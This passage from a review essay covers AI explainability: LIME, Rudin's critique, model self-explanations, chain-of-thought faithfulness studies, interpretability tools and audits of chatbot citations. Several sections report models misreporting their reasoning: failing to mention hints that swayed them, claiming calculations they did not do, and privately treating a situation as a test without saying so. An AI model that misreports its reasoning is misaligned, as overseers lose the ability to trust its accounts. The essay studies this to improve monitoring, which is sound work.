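An imperfect surrogate can still reveal real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen. The explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. This led the researchers to a problem that the accuracy figure had hidden, and they confirmed it in the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

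### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, it would equal that model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and users cannot rely on it if they cannot tell which cases those are.

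This argument is convincing against a surrogate for a whole model, but less so against a local explanation. "The filter gave 0.9 because both words were there, and would have given 0.2 without either" is completely true of the four versions of the email, although it covers no other email. Ribeiro and colleagues claimed only this local fidelity. But users may apply a local explanation to cases it doesn't cover. Finale Doshi-Velez, a computer scientist at Harvard, has compared such partial views to a snapshot of a mountain, in which a small area can look flat.

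Rudin's more serious complaint is that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different inputs. COMPAS is a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula to its scores, found that the formula depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, which most such programs use. Rudin thought it entirely possible that COMPAS did not depend on race beyond those correlations. The formula might therefore have matched COMPAS's scores fairly well while misdescribing how COMPAS calculated them.

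LIME partly addresses this problem because it makes its own altered inputs. With access to the model, it could change a defendant's recorded race and leave age and criminal history alone, which is impossible with a fixed set of court records. But the altered inputs can be unrealistic, and a model's reaction to a mangled text may be a poor guide to how it treats normal text.

Rudin also objected that an explanation can be accurate but leave out almost everything of interest. A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's output. In Rudin's example, the map for why a photograph might show a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map for why it might show a transverse flute. The maps show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them. Likewise, if a chatbot correctly highlighted the source text that affected its answer, the highlighting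 would not show how the chatbot used that text.

Rudin suggested calling such outputs "summaries of predictions" or "trends", and wanted developers to use interpretable models in the first place. A model made of three rules about age and number of past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. Using more factors also creates more chances for data-entry mistakes. If people get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates Rudin's proposal that nobody should use an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects someone's life unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

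The proposal is sensible for bail and loans, where the data are tables of meaningful facts. Rudin's evidence on accuracy comes mostly from data of that kind. But no list of rules can answer open questions about arbitrary documents. Some researchers are building language models designed to be interpretable, but organisations that want a chatbot today have to use an opaque one. They cannot follow Rudin's main advice, so they need to know how far to trust post-hoc explanations.

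### When one prediction has several explanations

Boris Babic of the University of Toronto thinks post-hoc explanations add nothing to our understanding of opaque models, because the reasons they supply are not unique. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, Babic gave the example of a judge who denies a prisoner parole and a court clerk who says it was because the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt. The clerk's story fits the facts, but so would many others, so it explains little.

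The clerk's story would not survive an experiment, though. If the prisoner came back in a blue shirt and the judge still said no, the clerk would be wrong. LIME runs experiments of this kind on the model, so its explanations are better grounded than the clerk's. But experiments do not always leave a single explanation standing. The fraud filter gives at least three reasonable scores for the word "urgent":

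- Deleting it from the full email lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.2, so its effect is 0.7.
- Adding it to an email with neither word leaves the score at 0.2, so its effect is 0.
- Averaging the two gives 0.35, which is also its Shapley value, a measure that averages a part's effect over every order in which the parts could be added.

LIME also gives 0.35 if it counts all the versions equally. If it ignores the version with neither word because that version least resembles the original, the best fit becomes $-0.5 + 0.7a + 0.7b$ and the weight doubles to 0.7. So two tools can give different weights for the same word without either being wrong, even when we know the filter's behaviour completely. They measure different things about the word, and a user who gets only a number cannot tell which one it measures.

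Any method that gives each word one score, for users to add up, will have this problem. Deleting both words lowers the filter's score by 0.7, but deleting either one alone also lowers it by 0.7, and those two effects add up to 1.4. No pair of word scores can therefore be right about all three deletions. This is a small case of an impossibility result for feature attribution, which applies whenever a model responds to parts in combination, as language models constantly do. A method can also report scores for combinations, and one score per word is good enough for questions about single deletions, but neither approach provides a simple list that explains the prediction in general.

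LIME's explanations also vary because it samples altered copies of the input at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that this makes the explanation itself uncertain, before anyone interprets it. Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed LIME, considered it fairly robust to this noise because samples far from the original input have little influence. Developers can also repeat the procedure and report how much the explanation's weights change.

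A harsher test is to explain a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several explanation methods, including feature attribution and some causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations for such networks. Their title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard analyses found regions of its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. If a saliency map shows a dog's outline for a network that has never learned about dogs, the outline must come from the image or the method. Rudin had noted that such maps tend to highlight edges whatever the class.

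Méloux and colleagues want researchers to keep explaining models, but to treat the explanations as statistical estimates with stated uncertainty and test them against alternatives such as a random network. Neuroscientists likewise kept using brain scanners and corrected their statistics. Citations should be tested the same way, and a page that software finds after the model has answered would fail the test.

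Babic and Doshi-Velez both think people overvalue mechanistic explanations. Babic observed that patients take prescribed drugs without understanding how they work, because regulators make sure that someone has tested them. That is a good argument for testing AI systems, but testing does not explain why a model refused a particular person, just as a successful drug trial does not explain why the drug failed for a particular patient.

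### Explanations that models write about themselves

LIME and saliency maps at least compute something from the model, but most people who want an explanation from a chatbot just ask it. Sarkar (2024) argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that the replies are not really explanations, because the model produces them like any other text, by predicting one token at a time. Sarkar called them "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. LIME's output, by contrast, is what Sarkar called a "mechanismal" explanation, one that represents facts about how the model made its prediction.

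Sarkar's example of the danger is a group of New York lawyers who filed a brief with court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that it was and that they could find it in legal databases, but this answer had no better basis than the first.

Sarkar went further and called it theoretically impossible for a self-explanation to reflect the process behind an answer if the model has no access to information about that process. But a transformer has access to some of this information when it writes its explanation, because each new token can draw on intermediate values that the network computed for earlier tokens, including those of its own answer. Whether the model uses this information is an empirical question, and recent experiments support a more favorable view of self-explanations than Sarkar's.

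Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and asked for an explanation of each answer. Another model, acting as the observer, then predicted the first model's answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects. It did so once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

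$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% of the time with it, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases and five observers, the 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some privileged access to their own workings. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) describes such access as a central open question in the field, since an outside model might be able to simulate the same apparent self-knowledge.

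The explanations still did not produce most of the possible improvement, and between 5% and 15% of them were so misleading that all five observers predicted wrongly. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Each explanation made sense on its own, and the inconsistency appeared only when the researchers asked the second question.

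A self-explanation is therefore informative but can't be trusted without checking. Sarkar recommended that chatbots warn users about this, and thought exoplanations could still help people think critically about an answer. But Sarkar counted the web links in Microsoft Copilot as "true explanations" because they rely on authorities separate from the model. This is a different standard from the one Sarkar applied to self-explanations, which was whether they reflect the process that produced the output. A web link may not reflect that process either.

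### Whether written reasoning drives the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text isn't strictly post-hoc, because it comes before the answer and can influence it. It is therefore more likely to be the model's actual reasoning than an explanation written afterwards.

To test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful, researchers usually ask it a multiple-choice question, then repeat the question with a hint suggesting an answer. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint caused the change, and faithful reasoning should mention it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran such tests on reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that for some kinds of hint the models acknowledged the influence as little as 25% of the time.

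A follow-up study tested 12 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with six kinds of hint, and checked the reasoning separately from the answer shown to the user. The models acknowledged the hint in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers, so someone who reads only the answer can miss an influence that the reasoning mentions. However, these figures come from keyword searches, which can show that a model mentioned the hint but not that it admitted relying on it.

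Estimates of how often models are honest about their reasoning depend heavily on the measure. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automatic judge rated 69.7% of the responses faithful, while another procedure rated 82.6% faithful. The two differed most on hints that played on the model's tendency to agree with the user. The paper also found that models were less open about hints involving social pressure than about hints involving rule-breaking.

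Hint tests are also narrow. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a method for training models to give more faithful reasoning that improved results by 35 percentage points on a hint test but by only 2 on general benchmark questions. A hint also offers a shortcut, so the model may have little need for the reasoning it writes. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. A model that can multiply two long numbers only by writing down the intermediate results has to use them. On an easy question, it may settle on the answer early and then write reasoning that doesn't affect it.

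Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the written steps and checks whether they carry through to the answer. For example, a researcher can change an intermediate result from "12" to "13" and let the model continue. If the answer changes accordingly, it depended on that step, but if it stays correct, the model reached it another way. The paper finds that task difficulty affects how much the reasoning matters.

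Other experiments intervene inside the network. Many of these rely on a drop in accuracy, which is weak evidence that a particular step mattered because almost any damage to a model makes it perform worse. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) avoids this problem by making changes that should lead to one specific new answer and counting a success only if the model gives that answer. It also runs the ordinary text-based test on the same questions to measure how far the two tests disagree.

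Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked for internal concepts that are active both when a model reasons in writing and when it answers directly. They then removed those shared concepts and measured how much the probability of the answer fell. The drop varied a lot across layers and was largest in the middle-to-late ones. Its size did not correspond to how well the concepts in the reasoning matched those behind the answer. A chain of thought can therefore involve the right concepts without those concepts driving the answer.

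If a model's written reasoning is most faithful when the model needs it, its value as an explanation should fall as models need it less. That already seems to be happening. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

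### What work on model internals delivers

Researchers can also look inside the network instead of relying on the model's own explanation. Anthropic's circuit-tracing work, which found the step through Texas in the Dallas question, has also found evidence that the model's account of itself was false. In one case, Claude claimed to have done a calculation, but Josh Batson, an Anthropic researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the team's techniques found "no evidence at all of this having occurred". The techniques capture only part of what the network does, so this doesn't prove that no calculation took place, but it is far more than a reader could have learned from the text alone.

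Such traces take hours of expert work, so researchers have looked for ways to turn activations into words directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into a description in English, and the second rebuilds the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried much of its information. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions showed that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The researchers supported the finding with independent methods, which was necessary because the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true descriptions.

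Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that is better at finding the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. They ask readers to treat this work as they would early results at a lab meeting.

These tools can reveal that a model represents something internally, but that is not the same as showing why it gave an answer. To test the difference, Karvonen and colleagues first collected cases of odd behaviour and looked for the causes by editing the prompt. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program that called `randomNum(10, 2)`. This call returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts, for instance as 2 to 9. The function's parameters were named `max` and `min`. When the researchers renamed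 them `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts, which showed that the original names had caused it.

They then gave another AI system a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some versions of this predictor could use one of three tools that read activations, including the English descriptions from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method. None of the tools improved the predictions. The tools often picked up both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected the two. When an edit did change the behaviour, the English descriptions explicitly stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

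This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to read explanations directly from a network, but it does not count against interventions such as replacing Texas with California. The predictors could read the activations but not alter them, because altering them would have come close to running the experiment they were meant to predict. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, where investigators had to find a hidden quirk that researchers had trained into a model. The tools seem better at discovering what is in a network than at predicting how it will respond to a change. The cheapest reliable explanations in the study came from editing the prompt and watching what happened, which cost about $1 to $2 per investigation and is similar to what LIME did in 2016.

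In Lindsey's account of Anthropic's priorities, complete explanations of a model's mechanisms have proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving feasible. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such translations, but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

Cammarata disputes that complete accounts are out of reach, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers gave up too early because they misread their first evidence. Many had come to believe that studying single neurons was hopeless because networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. With better tools, Cammarata now estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about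 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the numbers depend on what counts as a single job. If it holds up, it would make opaque models much less opaque. But even after learning what each neuron responds to, a researcher would still have to work out how thousands of neurons combined to produce a particular answer, and then confirm it by changing some of them.

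## How do AI systems attach sources, and what do readers gain from them?

Changing neurons to see what happens takes expertise and access to the network. Most people who use a chatbot have neither, and see only an answer with links beside it. What they can infer from a link depends on how the software attached it, especially whether the model had the page in its context when it answered.

### When the source enters the process

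In the simplest design, the model answers from what it learned in training, and software then searches for a document that matches each sentence. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, tested this design as part of ALCE, a benchmark for answers with citations. They gave ChatGPT questions without any documents, compared each sentence of its answers with 100 passages returned by a search, and cited the closest match. On ambiguous factual questions, the citations fully supported only 26.7% of the sentences. When ChatGPT had five passages in its context and cited them as it wrote, the citations fully supported 73.6%.

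ChatGPT's answers were hardly worse without documents. It gave 38.3% of the expected short answers to these questions, compared with 40.4% when it had documents. On "why" and "how" questions, it did better without them. Gao, Yen and colleagues found that irrelevant passages distracted the model, and that its answers from memory were often correct but worded unlike any passage, which made them hard to match to a source. A missing or weak citation was therefore a poor guide to whether an answer was right.

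Because the software finds the page only after the model has answered, the link can offer no more than corroborative attribution.

A RAG system can also retrieve passages, let the model answer from them, and then run a second search to decide which passage to cite for each sentence. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested a version of this by removing the citations from answers Llama 3.1 70B had written and having a smaller model, trained for the task, add new ones. The new citations fully supported fewer sentences than the originals (54.8% against 61.4%), but more of them were relevant (65.9% against 58.1%). The same answers therefore had two different sets of citations, even though the way Llama had produced the answers was unchanged.

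The smaller model could compare an answer with the passages, but it could not observe what happened inside Llama. A reader can infer that a cited passage was available to the answering model if the second search covers only the passages that model received, but not if it covers the whole web.

In the third design, the model writes its own citations inline. The software numbers the passages in the context and instructs the model to cite them, and the model generates each citation number as a token, like the rest of its answer. A reader can infer that the cited passage was in the context and that the same model wrote the sentence and chose the number. An inline citation is therefore a kind of self-explanation, and it can be wrong in the same way as Claude's claim to have carried the 1. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites work by van Dort and Heuss, who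 looked inside one such model and found that whether it adds a citation is separate from whether its statement came from the cited passage.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing while writing with citing afterwards on four datasets. The study found a consistent trade-off between how much of an answer the citations covered and how often they were correct. In both designs, citation quality depended mainly on retrieval.

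Some systems require the model to quote its evidence as well as name the document. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) tested this with two small open models in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*. On biomedical questions, one model scored 58 out of 100 for citing the right documents but only 6 for quoting the right passage within them. The researchers then blocked every token that would make a quotation differ from the document as the model wrote it. This guarantees that the quotation is real, but the model writes the quotation after the claim, so the claim may still have come from memory. In the same study, 81.8% of the citations on the biomedical questions pointed to the first two of the five documents in the context, which suggests that a document's position affects whether a model cites it.

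Models also differ from people over which sentences need a citation. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed 402 people pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and asked which sentence in each pair should have a citation. People most often chose medical statements. Eleven models agreed with them only about 60% of the time and tended to pass over sentences with numbers or personal names. The models also favoured sentences that Wikipedia's editors had marked "citation needed" up to 27% more than people did, probably because that label appeared so often in their training data.

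The last design selects the evidence before writing. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) describes a system that picks out short stretches of the source text and then writes from them, which records the source of each sentence. People needed almost 50% less time to check the facts because the citations pointed to much shorter pieces of text. This design gives the best grounds for linking an answer to its source, since the selection determines what text the model has to work from. It still doesn't prove that link, because the model can also draw on what it learned in training.

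According to the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), 58% of research methods that cite external documents retrieve them before answering, and 18% search afterwards. In another 20%, the evidence comes with the task, as when someone asks for a summary of a report.

In many commercial products, as Ando and Harada note, the model decides when to search and where to put citations. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers to mental health questions, found that GPT-5.4 mini searched the web for only 50.3% of 380 requests. The model answered the rest at length without citations. The absence of links in those answers meant that it had retrieved nothing. But *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating displayed citations as a complete record of retrieval, because systems seem to visit pages that they do not cite.

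Citations are harder still to interpret when several AI agents share the work. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) studied a "deep research" system, where some agents gather material and pass notes to another that writes the report. In one case, an agent took statistics from several documents in its context but cited only an OECD report that did not contain them. The writing agent then copied both the statistics and the citation.

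### How researchers judge support

Most research on citations examines only whether the source supports the statement. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a test that later studies have widely adopted. A statement $s$ is attributable to a source $P$ if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to P, s".

The judge first has to know what the statement means in context. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". The judge rewrites this as a full sentence that names Harrison and the album. The source doesn't state his age, but it gives his date of birth as February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. The statement still counts as supported by the source because anyone can work out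 his age from those dates.

By design, the test does not assess whether the source is reliable or the statement is true, so an answer that repeats a misprint from the source page passes. Like Worledge and colleagues' definition of corroborative attribution, it does not assess the model either.

Human judges are slow and expensive, so ALCE replaces the listener with an entailment model, a neural network trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Let $\phi(P, s)$ be 1 if the entailment model finds that $s$ follows from $P$, and 0 if it does not. For a sentence $s$ with a set of cited passages $C$,

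$$\text{recall}(s) = 1 \ \text{ if } C \text{ is not empty and } \phi(C, s) = 1$$

and otherwise recall is 0. Citation recall for a whole answer is the average over its sentences. Citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant. A citation $c$ is irrelevant if it does not support the sentence alone and the other citations support it without $c$:

$$\phi(c, s) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ \phi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1$$

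Citations on a sentence that lacks full support also count as failures.

Suppose a chatbot writes four sentences about the Moon and attaches five citations. Page 1 gives the Moon's diameter, page 2 gives the Earth's, page 3 gives the distance between them, and page 4 is about tides.

| Sentence | Pages cited | Fully supported? | Relevant citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon is 3,475 kilometres across. | 1 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
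| That is just over a quarter of the Earth's diameter. | 1 and 2 | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| On average, it is 384,400 kilometres from the Earth. | 3 and 4 | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| It formed about 4.5 billion years ago. | None | No | None |

Three of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 0.75. Four of the five citations are relevant, so precision is 0.8. Pages 1 and 2 both count as relevant for the second sentence because it needs both. The page about tides adds no support for the third. If the chatbot also cited that page for the fourth sentence, recall would stay the same and precision would fall to four out of six, or 0.67.

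Both scores measure citation correctness, so they would be the same if software had found all these pages after the model answered. Even a perfect score would not show that the model had read any of the pages.

Gao, Yen and colleagues also found that a program could get almost perfect citation scores by returning the top search result as its answer and citing it. ALCE therefore also measures fluency and correctness. Its entailment model agreed with human judges on 85.1% of decisions about recall and 77.6% of those about precision. It is stricter than people on precision because it cannot detect partial support. The model is accurate enough to compare systems, but its judgement of any single citation is quite uncertain.

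### How well deployed systems do

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) is an early audit in which human judges evaluated answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The 1,450 queries ranged from ordinary Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Answers the judges rated more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suspected this was because some systems copied closely from web pages, which made their citations accurate but their answers less relevant.

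The systems they tested are long out of date, but newer ones still make many such mistakes. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from five companies 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums. They chose forums where good answers need expert knowledge, on subjects from medicine and law to programming. They downloaded the cited pages where they could and had an AI judge check 761,495 citations against them. In 30.6% of cases the answer distorted its source, and in 27.1% the source was of an unsuitable type, such as a personal blog cited for a medical question. On samples, the judge agreed well with human annotators.

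No model did well at both choosing suitable sources and representing them accurately. GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, chose an unsuitable source for only 8.0% of its citations but distorted the source in 42.3%. Claude Haiku chose an unsuitable source for 30.1% and distorted the source in 12.3%. When a model distorted a source, the page usually did not support the sentence at all. The choice of sources depended mostly on the company, which suggests that each company's search system affects it more than the language model does.

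In one case, Seo and colleagues asked ten models about vitamin A in fish oil, and all ten reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it accurately. Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs, and 80–100% of those citations did not support what the models had written. The conclusion therefore did not depend on having a good source. The models might have drawn it from their weights or from pages they did not cite, and the links alone do not show which.

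Results in medicine are no better. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* reports on SourceCheckup, a 2025 study in which Wu and colleagues automated citation checking and found that between 50% and 90% of responses from seven models lacked full support from their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, sources failed to support about 30% of individual statements. The figures for whole responses are higher partly because one unsupported statement is enough to fail a response. Seo and colleagues saw the same effect with Claude Sonnet, which distorted 13.1% of its citations but had at least one distorted citation in 62.9% of its answers.

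In the most recent large audit, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) submitted 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and examined its AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results. They estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements they could check, with an uncertainty range of 45% to 69%. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. When one parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

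Measured rates of unsupported claims depend heavily on the questions and on the judge. Agnoli and colleagues note that an earlier study of AI Overviews found only 11% of claims unsupported, but it used simpler questions outside medicine and a different AI judge. They also corrected their own results because their classifier was stricter than people. The raw percentages therefore don't show that citations have become worse since 2023.

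More importantly, they found that how well the citations supported an overview was unrelated to its accuracy. They graded the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question, and the correlation between citation support and the quality of the medical content was 0.01. Overviews without citations scored 40.4% for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations scored 39.2%. On shorter questions there was a very weak correlation of 0.06.

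Agnoli and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The pages may be outdated or fail to reflect medical consensus. Gemini, the model behind the overviews, may rely more on its weights than on the pages. Or the system may write an answer and then look for pages that fit it, which researchers call post-rationalization. The audit did not compare Gemini's answers with and without retrieval, so, as the researchers acknowledge, it cannot distinguish between these explanations. But the result is still evidence against treating a citation as a sign that the answer is right.

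News audits support the same conclusion, though less firmly. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models. GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its responses and was accurate in 85.0%, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in 84.7% and was accurate in 93.7%. Citation rate and accuracy were not significantly correlated across the six models, but six is too few to rule out a correlation.

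### What readers do with the links

Even an accurate citation helps readers only if they look at it or learn something from its presence. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, which Ding, Facciani and colleagues presented at the 2025 AAAI conference on AI, describes an experiment on how citations affect trust. In the experiment, 303 people put ten questions of their own to ChatGPT and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no citations, one or five. Some of those who saw citations got relevant pages, while others got pages that the system had found for other people's questions.

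Even random citations made people trust answers more, though relevant ones raised trust further. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. People checked citations in 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had them, where "checking" meant hovering over the number to see the web address. They must have read a page and compared it with the answer even less often.

People who checked also gave lower trust ratings. When they checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Checking may have lowered their trust by exposing the bad links, but Ding and colleagues did not assign people to check, so they may have checked because they already had doubts. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern in a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, where people who trusted the system less used the evidence more. One participant explained,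 "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

Ding and colleagues describe citations as a common way for language model systems to convey explainability. In their experiment, software found every relevant link by running a Google search on ChatGPT's finished answer. None of the links could have explained how ChatGPT reached that answer, but they still raised trust.

The format of a citation may make little difference to how much readers trust an answer. Do, Dugan and colleagues (2024), in *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, showed 104 employees of a technology company an answer about Beyoncé's films that was about half wrong, next to the Wikipedia paragraph it came from. One version used reference numbers to link parts of the answer to sentences in the paragraph, and another highlighted the parts of the paragraph that the answer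 had used. On a seven-point scale, trust rose from 2.63 with neither to 3.40 with the numbers and 3.23 with the highlighting. The difference between the two formats was not significant.

So both formats raised trust in an answer full of mistakes. Participants also found its accuracy harder to judge, and their rating for ease of judging it fell from 4.29 to 3.81 with either format. Some felt overwhelmed or distracted. The study was limited because everyone saw the same example and the plain version always came first, so part of the change may reflect growing familiarity with the text. When Do and colleagues instead coloured each phrase by how well it matched the source, participants found the answer easier to judge.

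*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large preregistered experiment with more encouraging results. It measured reliance, meaning whether people act on an answer and not just how they rate it. Explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. When sources were provided, people were less likely to accept incorrect answers. If that result holds generally, sources help readers avoid errors in a way that explanations alone do not.

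In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) tested whether accurate information about sources helps people choose between answers. They showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers, one better than the other, and asked which they trusted more. The workers then saw the same pairs with added information, such as supporting passages for the better answer and a notice that the other had no traceable origin. In 300 comparisons, the workers chose the better answer 84 times without this information and 165 times with it. Links from individual statements to their sources changed slightly more choices than a list of passages did.

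This is a large effect, but the study design favoured sources. The workers saw only true information, including notices that described the weaker answer's faults. A commercial chatbot that answers from memory rarely discloses that its answer has no traceable origin, and may instead attach a page that matches the answer. The workers also ignored sources when they thought a question was a matter of opinion, and often preferred a weaker answer because it was clearer or more practical.

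Sources seem to help most when readers can see the evidence without leaving the answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reviews studies in which people often failed to follow links but engaged more with evidence shown in the interface, such as in a drop-down panel. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that opened a window with the steps and results of the data analysis behind a claim. These citations tended to make correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect ones less so, as a good explanation should. But they pointed to a record of the analysis itself, which is much closer than a web page to an account of how the claim arose.

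Drawing on earlier studies, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports that access to sources can help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust when they only weakly support the answer. These findings on reliance and trust are compatible because readers benefit from the evidence when they use it, but may be worse off if they notice only that it exists.

### When accurate sources mislead

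Checking each sentence against its source does not catch every problem. *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (2025) argues that current systems often use cited sources to produce responses that are "narrowly accurate but pragmatically highly misleading". According to its conference abstract, the main faults are that systems take facts out of context, leave out important sources and reinforce patients' misconceptions. The paper bases this on a large analysis of real systems' answers to questions about disputed diagnoses and the safety of medical procedures.

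Suppose a patient asks why an operation is safe. A chatbot answers that most patients recover within a week and that serious complications are rare, and it cites a hospital's website for both. Both statements are on the site, so the answer would have perfect citation recall and precision. But the next paragraph on the site, which the chatbot left out, warns that the operation is dangerous for people with a heart condition, and a patient with one would be misled. The chatbot also didn't question the patient's assumption that the operation was safe.

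Omissions are common in practice. Agnoli and colleagues found that missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that Google's overviews lost, and stated errors for 11%. A measure that tests only the sentences in the answer cannot detect what the answer leaves out.

An answer people can check is still better than one they cannot. Liu and colleagues treat verifiability as a precondition for trusting a generative search engine. They would require a citation even for "The Pope is Catholic", since what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. Whether verifiability also makes a system transparent is a separate question, but it clearly helps the patient, who can open the page the chatbot cited and find the missing warning. Without the link, the patient would have to know what to search for.

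This reply is right about what a link makes possible. It is weaker as a defence of how chatbots present links now, because so few people open them and links make an answer more persuasive to those who don't. For a patient who never opens the page, the link may make the misleading answer more dangerous. A chatbot could reduce that risk by showing the relevant passage beside its answer, with enough surrounding text to include the warning.

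## Did the model use the source it cites?

A patient who opens a cited page can see whether it supports the chatbot's advice, but not whether the chatbot took the advice from it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) proposed a definition of a citation that reflects where an answer came from, and tested how often one model's citations failed to meet it.

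### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat and colleagues treat a citation as a link between a statement $s$ and a document $a$. Because the statement may be only a word or two, they distinguish it from the claim $c$ that it expresses. In one of their examples, a model answering a question about penguins attaches a citation to the word "tallest", and the claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. The citation is faithful if

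- $a$ is among the documents that the system retrieved and put in the context,
- $a$ supports $c$, and
- $a$ causally affected $c$.

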